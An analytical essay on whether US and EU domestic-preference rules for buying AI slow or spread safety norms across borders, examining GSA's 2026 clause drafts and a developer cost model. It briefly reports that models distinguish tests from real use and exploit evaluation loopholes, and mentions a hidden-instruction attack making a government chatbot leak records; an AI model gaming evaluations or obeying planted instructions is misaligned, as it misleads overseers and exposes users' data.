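# Do domestic-preference rules for AI slow or spread safety norms across borders?

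## What a domestic-preference rule is and how a safety norm crosses a border

A domestic-preference rule favours or requires products made or controlled domestically, usually in public purchasing. Governments have written such rules for steel, buses and weapons for generations, and some now write them for artificial intelligence. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the agency that negotiates many of the US government's contracts, circulated a draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have required contractors to "use only American AI Systems". The agency later softened the clause, but the original wording is a simple case to start with. If an American agency may buy only American AI, American developers might still adopt a safety practice that a developer worked out in Paris or London, adopt it years later, or never hear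 of it.

### From a price advantage to a ban

The mildest preference is a price advantage, where the buyer adds a set percentage to every foreign bid before comparing it with the domestic ones. With a margin of 20%, a French bid of $1 million counts as $1.2 million and loses to an American bid of $1.15 million. When price is only one criterion, the buyer can use points to similar effect, for example by scoring bids out of 100 and reserving 10 points for products developed at home. In both cases, a foreign supplier that is sufficiently better or cheaper still wins.

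A local-content requirement is harder to overcome with a lower bid. The supplier must source a set share of the product's value or parts from the home country. Such rules are harder to apply to AI than to buses, because it is unclear how to divide a language model's value among its chips, training data, engineers and data centre. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and the leading models learn from data gathered around the world. A high enough required share, read literally, could disqualify every model on the market, including domestic ones.

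Under a control test, the buyer looks at who owns the supplier or can legally command it, not at the parts. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so a model built in its London offices would fail an American test based on where the work happened but could well pass one based on ownership. A French company that trained its model in a Virginia data centre would get the opposite results.

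The strongest rule is an outright ban. The other rules don't rank quite so neatly, because a control test determines who counts as domestic but not what happens to everyone else. The American redraft of June 2026 combined a demanding test with a fairly mild consequence. It required contractors to "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies free of foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

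A rule's effect on safety norms also depends on whom it excludes. A rule that keeps Chinese models out of American ministries does not directly reduce exchange between American and British developers, but one that requires American ownership excludes both Mistral, a French developer, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one. The June redraft contained both kinds of condition, and Crowell & Moring list the US-control criteria and the adversary-government criteria separately. The European Commission has also proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to public bodies, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts. Only rules that exclude allies directly affect exchange between allied developers, meaning those in countries that have security ties and cooperate on AI safety, such as the US, the UK, EU members, Japan and Canada. Rules against adversaries may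 still have side effects on allies, such as paperwork about the origin of components, but these matter less.

### What developers have to share

A safety norm is a practice that developers come to treat as expected. One example is publishing a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company describes how it plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. It adds that most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. Where no law requires a good method, it spreads mainly because other developers learn of it and copy it.

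A company can read a rival's safety framework and publish a similar one within weeks, even if it lacks the staff and tests to carry it out. A count of published frameworks therefore measures how far the documents have spread, and the practice behind them could be spreading more slowly.

A shared evaluation is a test of an AI model for which organisations in different countries share methods, access or results. In 2024, for example, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic, before its release. Such sharing has become more valuable as testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If one institute learns to detect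 this behaviour, other institutes would want to use its method.

Incident information covers reports of harm, near misses, security breaches or unexpected model behaviour that others could learn from. For example, an outsider might hide an instruction in a document that makes a government chatbot leak records. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that both the March and the June drafts gave contractors 72 hours to report security incidents to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The March draft names no foreign recipient, so a developer in London whose system had the same weakness would hear of the leak only through some other arrangement.

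Safety frameworks cross borders more freely than incident reports. Companies publish their frameworks and sometimes advertise them, but they have reason to keep embarrassing incidents quiet, and governments may have their own reasons to classify them. A domestic-preference rule could plausibly make incident reports scarcer without affecting the exchange of published norms.

### Four channels across a border

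A developer that sells one product design in several countries makes many of its safety decisions once, for all of them. If it adds a safeguard to satisfy a British customer and ships the same model to Canada, Canadians get the safeguard too. This is attribute propagation, the spread of a product change made for one country's policy to the versions sold elsewhere. It is closely related to the California effect, in which standards rise in other countries because firms that export to a strict market want or apply its standard at home too. Attribute propagation requires foreign sales, because without them there is no version abroad for the change to reach.

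Buyers can also ask for a safety practice directly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) places public procurement under the government's "power of the purse", alongside tax policy and research grants, and separates it from the "power of the pen", which covers laws and regulations. For example, the final American clause, in force since October 2026, requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Such requirements can also apply to companies further down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) observe that the June draft covered developers and operators who might have no contract with the government, though the final clause narrowed that scope.

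A buyer's demand can cross a border only if a foreign supplier is free to bid or a domestic supplier exports the product it adapted for its government. The demands that spread this way need not favor safety. Under GSA's March draft, for example, a system "must not refuse" a request on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. Those policies could have included a company's decision to decline dangerous requests. Pullin and colleagues note that the June draft dropped the provision.

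Safety norms can cross borders without trade, through staff, research and professional bodies. An engineer who leaves a London laboratory for one in San Francisco brings her habits with her, and anyone can read a published paper on how to test a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is an example of this kind of exchange. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and its reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver.

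A purchasing rule can still hinder the spread of a safety norm. According to Pullin and colleagues, the March draft banned foreign components, including open-source data and research. If that ban had survived, an American contractor might have hesitated to build a British institute's published testing code into its product. The June draft allowed open-source components and published research from abroad, provided they posed no risk of foreign control.

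Regulators and public institutes can also agree to recognise the same standards, run tests together or share reports. Faveri and colleagues use the term regulatory interoperability for intentional overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries write the same technical standard into their own regulations. Such agreements don't formally require trade either, but in practice they may not be fully independent of it. A British institute has an obvious reason to test an American model that millions of Britons use, and the American developer has an obvious reason to let it. If British buyers used only British models, both would have less reason to cooperate. It is unclear how much less, because a dangerous model can do harm in countries where nobody buys it, and institutes know this.

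### The two links and the comparison that matters

The claim that domestic-preference rules affect the spread of safety norms depends on two links. The first is that the rules cause market division, a state in which buyers in each country use mostly national suppliers and few products sell in several countries. The second is that market division affects how norms spread. Each link needs separate evidence, because a study could show that purchasing rules reduce imports without showing what happens to safety practices.

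Market division is also distinct from having many sets of rules, because a single world market can have many sets of rules and a divided market can have the same rules on both sides. Faveri and colleagues describe AI governance as so crowded that firms are unsure which standards to follow, and cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards.

A domestic-preference rule may do little to divide a market if foreign suppliers sell little to public bodies. Suppose that public bodies account for 10% of a country's AI purchases and foreign suppliers win 20% of that business. A complete ban on foreign suppliers would then shift 2% of the national market to domestic ones. If foreign suppliers win 80%, the same ban would shift 8%. Singh and Sengupta describe large American companies as dominant in AI infrastructure and foundation models worldwide, so a US ban would probably displace few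 foreign sales, while the same ban by a European government would displace many more. The effect could be larger in either case if contractors drop foreign models from all their work to avoid running two systems, or if private buyers follow the government's choice.

The rule can also affect safety norms without dividing the market, if the contract contains a safety requirement. Let *a* be the market division the rule adds, *b* the change in adoption of safety norms per unit of added division, and *c* the rule's direct effect on norms. The total effect is then roughly *a* × *b* + *c*. The *a* × *b* term is small if *b* is near zero, even when *a* is large. It is also small if the rule hardly divides the market, even when *b* is strongly negative.

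All three quantities are differences from the same world without the rule. Comparing conditions before and after the rule would mislead, because governments tend to write these rules when they already trust foreigners less, and that distrust could make them share less about incidents regardless of what they buy. Such a comparison can also credit the rule with spreading a norm that would have spread anyway. For example, a European developer that adopts a safety framework a year after an American rule takes effect may have been about to do so already. The world without the rule also includes some secrecy, since allied developers already keep secrets from one another for commercial reasons.

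There are three main answers. The first is that the rules slow the spread of safety norms, because a divided market closes the channels that depend on trade (*b* is negative and *a* is large enough to matter). The second is that they help spread norms, because a government can use its buying power to write safety requirements into contracts, and its suppliers then export the result (*c* is positive and outweighs the rest). The third is that they matter little, because norms spread well enough through papers, people and public institutes (*b* is close to zero).

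To test both links for AI, a researcher would need purchasing records from countries with and without a rule, and dates at which developers in each actually changed their safety practice. Singh and Sengupta offer something different, a theoretical model of the choice between sovereignty and openness. In it a government divides a budget between data, computing power, models and "normative alignment", by which they mean local languages, values and cultural priorities and not safety practice. Separately, it picks a level of openness *O*, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. Openness brings a benefit of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which rises ever more slowly, and an exposure cost of *pO*. With a weight α on sovereignty and a sensitivity λ to risk, the best level of openness, where it falls between the two extremes, works out as

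*O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

That expression does not include spending on domestic AI. The modelled government can build as much domestic AI as its budget allows without becoming less open, so the model excludes any link from domestic preference to a divided market. The benefit of openness is also an assumption, built into the shape of a curve. Singh and Sengupta conclude that AI sovereignty calls for managed interdependence rather than isolation, but in their equations isolation is the best choice whenever (1 − α)*gk* is no larger than λ*p*, so the conclusion depends on the values chosen for these terms.

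## What the American and European rules require

Until 2025, American purchasing law was fairly open to software from allied countries. The Buy American Act of 1933 favours domestic goods, but federal purchasing regulations exempt commercial information technology from it. Under the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, suppliers from partner countries can compete on equal terms for contracts above a set value. The partners include the EU's members, the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea, but not China or India. For services, eligibility depends on where the supplier is established. Customers usually reach a large AI model over the internet, which looks more like buying a service than a product, so a French developer would have had a good case that it was eligible to sell its model to an American agency.

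The preference for American AI dates from April 2025, when the White House's budget office issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It directs agencies to maximise use of AI developed and produced in the United States, within existing law. The memo sets no quota or price margin and bans no suppliers, so trade-agreement partners kept their access. It also directs agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, and GSA issued its March 2026 draft under that guidance, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

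The draft was much stricter than the memo. In PubKGroup's *GSA Rolls Out New Standard AI Clause*, the procurement lawyer Stephen Bacon notes that the draft went beyond existing federal sourcing standards by prohibiting foreign systems and foreign-controlled components. GSA also skipped the usual rulemaking procedure. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), the agency released the text as part of a periodic update to its Schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which agencies buy commercial products, and allowed very little time for comments.

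### Whom the March draft shut out

Paragraph (a) of GSA's draft defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Paragraph (e)(2) allowed contractors to use only such systems, and also banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The definition depends on where a system was made, while the component ban depends on who made or controls the components. A supplier had to meet both requirements, so the draft would have excluded a model Google DeepMind built in London and a French company's model trained in Virginia.

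The ban in paragraph (e) made no exception for allies, so a British component counted the same as a Chinese one. It also made no exception for a foreign product that was much better or cheaper. Paragraph (j) let an agency and its contractor revise several parts of the clause for a single order, but not paragraph (e), so they could not agree to waive the ban for a particular purchase.

The draft did not define "component," which matters because developers build on each other's work. They fine-tune open models, train small models on the outputs of large ones and reuse published code, often without documenting the sources. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for enterprise software companies, argues that contractors often couldn't trace these origins. Its members, which include Canada's Cohere and Germany's SAP as well as OpenAI and Microsoft, have a commercial interest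 in looser rules, but the practical difficulty seems real. A contractor that couldn't prove the origin of a foreign testing tool would have found it safer to remove the tool.

### What the March draft did with safety information

Several paragraphs required good safety practice. Under (h)(2), a contractor had to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use or the quality of outputs. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new limitations. A developer that wanted to keep federal customers would therefore have had a reason to test each update for weakened safeguards. However, the parties could revise some paragraphs, including (h), for a single order, so an agency in a hurry could have agreed to drop the notice requirement.

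Paragraph (e)(6) gave the government a right to request existing documentation, such as system cards, which describe a model and its known limits. The right also covered the contractor's methods for testing compliance with the clause's rules on political bias. Because it applied only to existing documentation, a contractor with no record of a dangerous-capability test did not have to run one. Under (h)(1), contractors also had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new model, or 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. That would give an agency time to find faults in the new model while it could still use the old one.

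Paragraph (e)(4) set more detailed rules for incidents. The contractor had to report suspected as well as confirmed incidents within 72 hours to both the cybersecurity agency and the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. The report had to cover the nature of the incident, the data affected and the measures to prevent a recurrence, as far as the contractor knew them. The contractor also had to send daily updates until it had resolved the problem, and keep logs for at least 90 days.

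These reports would have covered only some of the events that safety researchers care about. The clause borrowed its definition of an incident from a federal information security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and breaches of security rules. A leak of prompts clearly fits that definition, but a model that deceives its user, or gives correct instructions for making a poison, may not. The June version kept the same definition, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made a similar complaint that contractors had no way to tell what counted as an AI-specific incident. The Coalition, an association of companies that sell to the government, mainly wanted to avoid duplicate reports, but its point also applies to safety.

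All this information went from the contractor to the US government. No paragraph required the government to pass it on to other developers or to allied institutes, and (e)(6) barred it from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation unless the law specifically required it to. The government could still have shared general lessons from an incident.

The draft similarly let the government keep its test results private. Under (i)(2), the government could test a deployed system at any time with its own benchmarks, including for safety, and the contractor had to supply tools for automated testing. The government could share the results with the contractor, but it had no duty to disclose the test data or methods, which the clause classed as government property.

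Agencies have a good reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The Business Software Alliance, objecting to the same provision in the June draft, wanted agencies to rely on public evaluation methods and give advance notice, which would make tests easier to prepare for and easier to game. But agencies could withhold methods as well as questions. If an American agency found a better way to detect hidden behaviour in a model, the paragraph did not stop it from telling the model's developer or a British institute, but neither had any right to be told.

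Paragraph (d)(5) restricted attribute propagation more directly. It covered "custom developments", meaning modifications, configurations and fine-tuned models that a contractor made specifically for the government. The contractor had to reserve them for the government's exclusive use, treat them as confidential and get written permission before using them for anyone else. If a contractor built a filter for a federal agency that caught malicious instructions hidden in documents, the contractor would have needed permission to add that filter to its commercial product. Without permission, neither Canadian nor private American customers would have benefited. A contractor could avoid this by developing the filter independently and selling it to the government as a standard feature, since the definition excluded such work. The restriction would have been the same even if foreign suppliers had been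 free to bid.

Restrictions on government data had a similar effect. Contractors could not use prompts or outputs from federal users to improve a model, and "eyes off" procedures limited human review of them. The March text let staff view the data when necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. Contractors also could not use government feedback to improve the system if it included government data and confidential information. The June draft kept this feedback rule, and the Coalition argues that a contractor that learned of a defect through such feedback could not fix it in its commercial product. That reading goes slightly further than the text, because the contractor might find the same defect in other customers' data. But the definition of government data included logs and metadata, so the restrictions would have covered much of the evidence of a fault.

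### Refusals and foreign safety laws

Two provisions could have discouraged safety practices that companies already had. One, in paragraph (d)(2)(ii), banned refusals based on a supplier's own policies. Under the same paragraph, suppliers did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), so the model could keep any refusals it had learned in training. The ban put at risk the safeguards around the model, such as a usage policy or a filter that blocks certain requests, when no law required them.

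The other provision required a contractor to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether it had adapted its system to a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". "Non-U.S. federal government" could refer to foreign governments, or to any authority other than the US federal government, including US states. "Commercial" might cover any private standard or only foreign ones. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* reads the phrase broadly, to include the EU's AI Act, its Digital Services Act and US state laws.

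On that reading, a developer that added a safeguard to satisfy the AI Act could keep it but would have to declare it. The Business Software Alliance says a similar duty in the June draft "creates a chilling effect on proactive investment". It also points out that companies often adopt transparency and human oversight measures for several reasons, including American law and customer demand, so it is hard to say which ones they adopted for Europe. The association gives no example of a developer that dropped a safeguard, but the effect is plausible, since a company selling to a government that prefers American AI may not want to give it a long list of changes made to comply with European rules.

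The disclosure duty matters for the spread of norms because it applies to American suppliers, whereas a ban on foreign models affects what foreign developers can sell. The duty adds a small burden to the California effect by singling out products that an American company has adapted to a stricter foreign market.

### From "only" to "maximize"

GSA published its revision on 17 June 2026. Its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), described the revision as a draft for gathering feedback before the agency took further action. The new text covered only large language models that processed government data, and it excluded models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors and those whose function was incidental to the purchase. But as Pullin and colleagues point out, it extended beyond Schedule contracts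 to all contracts that GSA administers.

Contractors now had to "maximize" their use of qualifying models, a return to the wording of the 2025 memo. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the criteria. An entity incorporated in the United States and subject to its law had to develop, manage and operate the model. No foreign government could have the power to compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model's security. Entities under the direction or control of adversary governments could not develop or operate core components. The draft used an existing federal list of adversaries, which includes China and Russia.

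Companies from allied countries were exempt from the adversary condition but not from the others. Mistral, as a French company, does not meet the incorporation test, and an American subsidiary that only resold its models would not count as their developer. Even American developers might have trouble with the foreign-compulsion test. A company with staff and servers in London is subject to British law, and it is legally unclear whether a British court order could reach sensitive details of its model. An American company with no foreign operations could comply most easily, but it would also be the least exposed to foreign safety practice.

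It is unclear how much "maximize" would have required. The word specifies no percentage, so a contractor could argue that it had used American models wherever suitable and chosen a French one for a task it did better. A cautious contractor might treat the preference as a ban to avoid having to make that argument. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the revision for making it easier for non-US companies to sell, but maintained that the control criteria still effectively banned open-source software.

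The allowance for open-source components and published research from abroad was a clearer improvement, although paragraph (f)(2)(iii) limited it to "incidental" components. The Coalition asked whether an open-source model with some foreign contributors still qualified if an American organisation maintained it. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the draft had no explicit exception for research and evaluation in isolated environments, a more specific problem for safety work. Companies routinely test foreign models to compare their performance and safety, and a contractor might have stopped doing so rather than risk a violation.

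The June draft kept most of the safety provisions, including the seven-day guardrail notice, the government's right to run tests and the contractor's duty to provide a traceable summary of how the model reached an output. Pullin and colleagues report that the government would now have to disclose its benchmarks if it relied on them to act against a contractor for bias. The draft also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the wording the Coalition quotes refers to "any incident" and no longer to a "confirmed or suspected" one. This could delay reports, because a contractor might wait until it was sure an incident had occurred. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to start the 72 hours only after an incident was confirmed.

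Lawyers disagree about whether GSA kept the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues write that GSA removed it, while Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed largely unchanged. Jones Walker, another law firm, also discusses a "no refusals" requirement in its commentary on the revised clause. Pullin and colleagues are probably right, because neither the Coalition nor the Business Software Alliance complains about such a ban. Both object to the June draft at length, and the Business Software Alliance discusses in detail the licence paragraph where the ban had been. A contractor's filters could still have conflicted with the rule against embedding ideological judgments, which the June draft made stricter.

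GSA also tightened the "eyes off" procedures to call for automated processing without human review of content. The Coalition noted that the draft did not make clear whether staff could still review data for safety or abuse. Limiting human review could reduce the number of incidents reported. If an agency employee used a model to plan a cyberattack, the developer's staff might never see the conversation, so the incident could go unreported despite the 72-hour deadline.

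The guardrail notice had a similar weakness. A contractor could report a weakened safeguard only after identifying it, so the requirement depended on developers announcing their changes or contractors testing for them. Most of the Coalition's members use or build on someone else's model and learn of changes from the developer's release notes, if at all. Large developers sell on standard terms that these companies can't renegotiate.

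### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final clause around the start of October 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that works as agency policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. Will reports that the clause took effect on 19 October, that contracting officers could use it earlier, and that they may choose whether to change existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from Wiley. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, was still to come in late November. As of December 2026, the clause applies to new purchases, but GSA can change it fairly easily.

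The final text covers government purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to models that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This exemption should remove most of the worry about testing foreign models in a laboratory.

GSA also created an exception for open AI that favours the most transparent developers. Prime contractors, who deal directly with the government, don't have to impose the origin and foreign-control requirements on suppliers of open-source components or "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exception doesn't cover "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Many of the best-known open models, including Mistral's, are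 open-weight. A European developer that wanted to reach American agencies through a contractor would have some reason to publish its training data, which would help outside researchers study the model. But publishing the data would also give away something of commercial value, so the incentive may be too weak to change much.

GSA kept the seven-day guardrail notice and the government's right to test for safety, but it narrowed the clause so that the only subcontractors it covers are those that handle government data. A developer whose model runs entirely on a contractor's own servers might fall outside the clause. The contractor would then have to spot a weakened safeguard on its own.

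Some of these terms could spread through private contracts. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy three of GSA's terms together: notice before a model changes, access to its successor and tests that the buyer runs itself. This is one blogger's advice, not evidence that companies have followed it. But it suggests how an American purchasing rule could influence safety practice abroad, since a Canadian bank can copy an American contract clause whether or not Canadian developers may sell to the American government.

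### The European proposal

The European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. The proposal includes four levels of sovereignty assurance and a preference in public purchasing for value created in the EU. It will not bind any buyer until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. Either can seek changes to the levels, the list of buyers that must apply them, or the weight of the preference.

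The level each buyer must demand determines how far such a system closes a market to allies. American suppliers may lose little if a ministry needs only the lowest level for its public website, but they could lose the ministry as a customer if it needs the highest level for every chatbot. A preference for EU value, by contrast, can make a foreign bid less competitive without disqualifying it.

The framework that the Commission adopted in October 2025 for its own cloud purchases also has four levels, above a starting point of no sovereignty. At the first, EU law formally applies but non-EU companies control the service. At the second, EU law is enforceable, though important foreign dependencies remain. The third allows only marginal foreign control, and the fourth requires complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. An American cloud company could plausibly reach the second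 level with European data centres and suitable contracts, but it could not reach the fourth without giving up control of the service. Bids also receive a weighted score on eight criteria, with the supply chain counting most, at 20%. The new Act need not copy these definitions, but they show that one set of levels can contain both a mild preference and an outright exclusion.

The 2025 framework's ownership rules do not distinguish between allies and adversaries. A British or Japanese parent company counts as non-EU, just as a Chinese one does. European governments worry in particular about the American CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. GSA's June draft addressed the same concern on the American side by requiring that no foreign government be able to compel disclosure. If both sides applied such tests strictly, a company subject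 to both legal systems would struggle to satisfy either.

Trade law sets some limits on domestic preference. The EU belongs to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, as do the US, the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea. To exclude these countries' suppliers from purchases that the agreement covers, the EU would probably have to invoke an exception, such as the one for essential security. That exception is easier to justify for AI that handles a defence ministry's records than for a city library's chatbot.

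Europe's main safety duties for AI come from a different law, the AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties apply to any such model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. An American company that lost its European government contracts would still have to report incidents as long as it sold the model to European businesses. The duties would lapse only if it left the EU market, so purchasing rules threaten incident reporting in Europe less than a general ban on foreign AI would.

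### Rules in other countries

Elsewhere, the rules differ widely in how they treat allies, and most predate government concern about advanced AI. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 bars public buyers from discriminating against suppliers from countries that have a relevant trade agreement with Britain. Canada introduced a Buy Canadian policy in December 2025 that favours domestic suppliers and content, at first in federal contracts worth at least C$25 million. India's 2017 order, as revised in 2020, gives preference to suppliers with at least 50% local content and generally limits those below 20% to global tenders. South Korea controls access through security certification for cloud services, and in 2023 it created a lower tier with less demanding rules on separating government data, which opened part of the market to American companies. China has given domestic products a 20% price advantage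 since January 2026, and goods that foreign companies make in China can qualify. The Indian and Chinese preferences depend mainly on where production takes place, and a supplier gains no advantage under them by testing its model more carefully.

| Rule | Test | Scope | Treatment of allies | Evaluation results and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-22 (2025) | Developed and produced in the US | Federal agencies' AI purchases | Preference for US products; trade-agreement access remains | Leaves the details to contracts |
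| US draft, March 2026 | Place of development, plus control of components | GSA contracts for AI capabilities | Banned, like all foreign suppliers | Incidents reported to US government in 72 hours; benchmarks may stay secret |
| US draft, June 2026 | US incorporation and freedom from foreign compulsion | Language models processing government data | Disfavoured; incidental components allowed | Same deadline; benchmarks revealed if used against a contractor |
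| US clause in force, October 2026 | Origin and foreign-control requirements | Government purchases of language-model products | Relief for fully open models, not open-weight ones | Government may test; notice of weaker guardrails in seven days |
| EU proposal, June 2026 | Four assurance levels, plus preference for EU value | Public purchasing, once adopted | Depends on the level a buyer must demand | No effect yet; AI Act duties apply separately |

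## A model of when a developer keeps one set of safety practices for all its markets

A rule that closes some contracts to foreign developers affects safety practice abroad only if it changes what those developers build. Suppose a developer based in country A could also sell in country B, where the law requires a safety practice that A does not, such as testing every new model for dangerous abilities. The developer must decide whether sales in B justify adopting the practice and, if so, whether to give all its customers the safer version or keep a separate version for B.

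Let *P* be the profit the developer would make in B from one generation of its model, before the costs of the practice. A domestic-preference rule in B puts a share *x* of that profit out of reach. Adopting the practice costs *K*. Extending it to customers in A costs a further *D*, which includes running costs and any sales lost because those customers like the safer version less. If the developer keeps a separate version for B, it pays *F* instead of *D*. It sells in B if

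(1 − *x*)*P* > *K* + min(*D*, *F*)

where min(*D*, *F*) is the smaller of the two costs. The practice reaches customers in A only if the developer sells in B and *D* is less than *F*.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, *P* = 90, *K* = 60, *D* = 10 and *F* = 15, all in millions of dollars. With no preference rule, one safer version for everyone costs 70 and two versions cost 75. The developer therefore sells the safer version everywhere and makes a profit of 20, and customers in A get a safeguard that their government does not require.

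As B closes its market, the developer breaks even when (1 − *x*) × 90 = 70, which puts the threshold at *x* = 22.2%. Until then, it stays in B and the norm spreads as before. Once *x* passes the threshold, the developer leaves B and has no reason to adopt the practice. So for a single developer, *b* (the change in adoption per unit of added market division) is zero up to the threshold and large at it, rather than constant. Smaller developers have lower thresholds because *K* does not shrink with sales. One with a *P* of 75 would leave once *x* passed 6.7%.

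A rule in A can stop the norm from spreading without affecting trade. Suppose A adds 10 to the cost of using a version built for foreign requirements. The American duty to disclose such changes might have a similar but smaller effect. *D* then rises to 20, which makes two versions cheaper than one. The developer keeps selling in B, so trade statistics don't change, but its customers at home get the less safe product.

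The table sets out these cases and adds one in which both countries have rules. *F* is 15 throughout.

| Rules in force | *x* | *D* | Profit left in B | Cost of complying | Net | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | 90 | 70 | +20 | One version; practice reaches A |
| B closes a fifth of its market | 20% | 10 | 72 | 70 | +2 | One version; practice reaches A |
| B closes two fifths | 40% | 10 | 54 | 70 | −16 | Leaves B |
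| A penalises foreign-adapted versions | 0% | 20 | 90 | 75 | +15 | Two versions; practice stays in B |
| B closes a fifth and A penalises | 20% | 20 | 72 | 75 | −3 | Leaves B |

In the last row, neither rule would have driven the developer out by itself.

*x* is a share of the developer's own profit in B. If the developer earns a tenth of that profit from public bodies, even a complete ban on foreign AI in public contracts would not drive it out of B unless many private buyers also stopped buying foreign AI in response.

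The developer's choice also depends on timing. If it has already spent the 60 when B closes two fifths of its market, it cannot recover that money by leaving. It compares the remaining 54 with a cost of 10 and stays, as it would until *x* reached 88.9%. A preference rule is therefore a greater threat to practices that developers have not yet paid for. But developers replace their models often, and each time they have to pay again for some safety work, such as testing.

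The example also assumes that B's law requires the practice of every developer that sells there, as the AI Act does for the most capable models. If only public buyers require it, and those buyers also exclude foreign developers, a foreign developer never has to meet the requirement. The American clause comes close to this for developers that fail its origin requirements, since they can still sell to American companies without giving notice of a weakened guardrail.

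### The Brussels effect

The model's reasoning comes from Bradford (2012), who argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU sets standards for much of the world through its market alone, without treaties or the consent of other governments. A shorter version of the argument, *Exporting Standards* (2014), gives five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, production must be "non-divisible", meaning that companies can't keep different standards in different markets or don't find it worthwhile.

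In the model, market size is *P*, and non-divisibility means that *F* is larger than *D*. Bradford's examples cover a wide range of *F*. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the two American companies could not merge in the US alone, so *F* was in effect infinite. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for the US and other crops for Europe, but they would need separate fields, equipment and storage, and some chose to grow only what the EU had approved. For working hours, *F* is close to zero, because a company can follow European labour law in Europe and ignore it elsewhere at almost no extra cost.

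A preference rule works against market size, because a developer gains nothing from a large market that is closed to it. Bradford gives an example from the car industry. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, while Korean and Japanese carmakers with large European sales followed it. The example fits the model, but the comparison is loose because the American and Asian companies differed in more than their exports. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* also lists Europe's "relatively open markets" among the main drivers of the effect. If that is right, a strong European preference for European AI would weaken one of the EU's own means of influence.

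Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their model, too, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU and then whether to sell one version or two, but they break the costs down further. *D* is the revenue the company loses by selling the compliant version outside the EU, plus the extra running costs. *F* is the cost of maintaining two products, plus the fixed cost of getting a separate product through other countries' rules. The revenue loss can be negative. If Canadian buyers, for example, take European compliance as a sign of quality, the company gains by extending the practice and will do so even if a separate version would cost nothing.

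### Which AI practices would travel

For AI, the cost of making two versions depends largely on how early in development they have to split. Siegmann and Anderljung call this split a fork. A company that forks early, in the training data or the training itself, pays twice for the most expensive part of the work, while a late fork in the settings or the user interface costs little.

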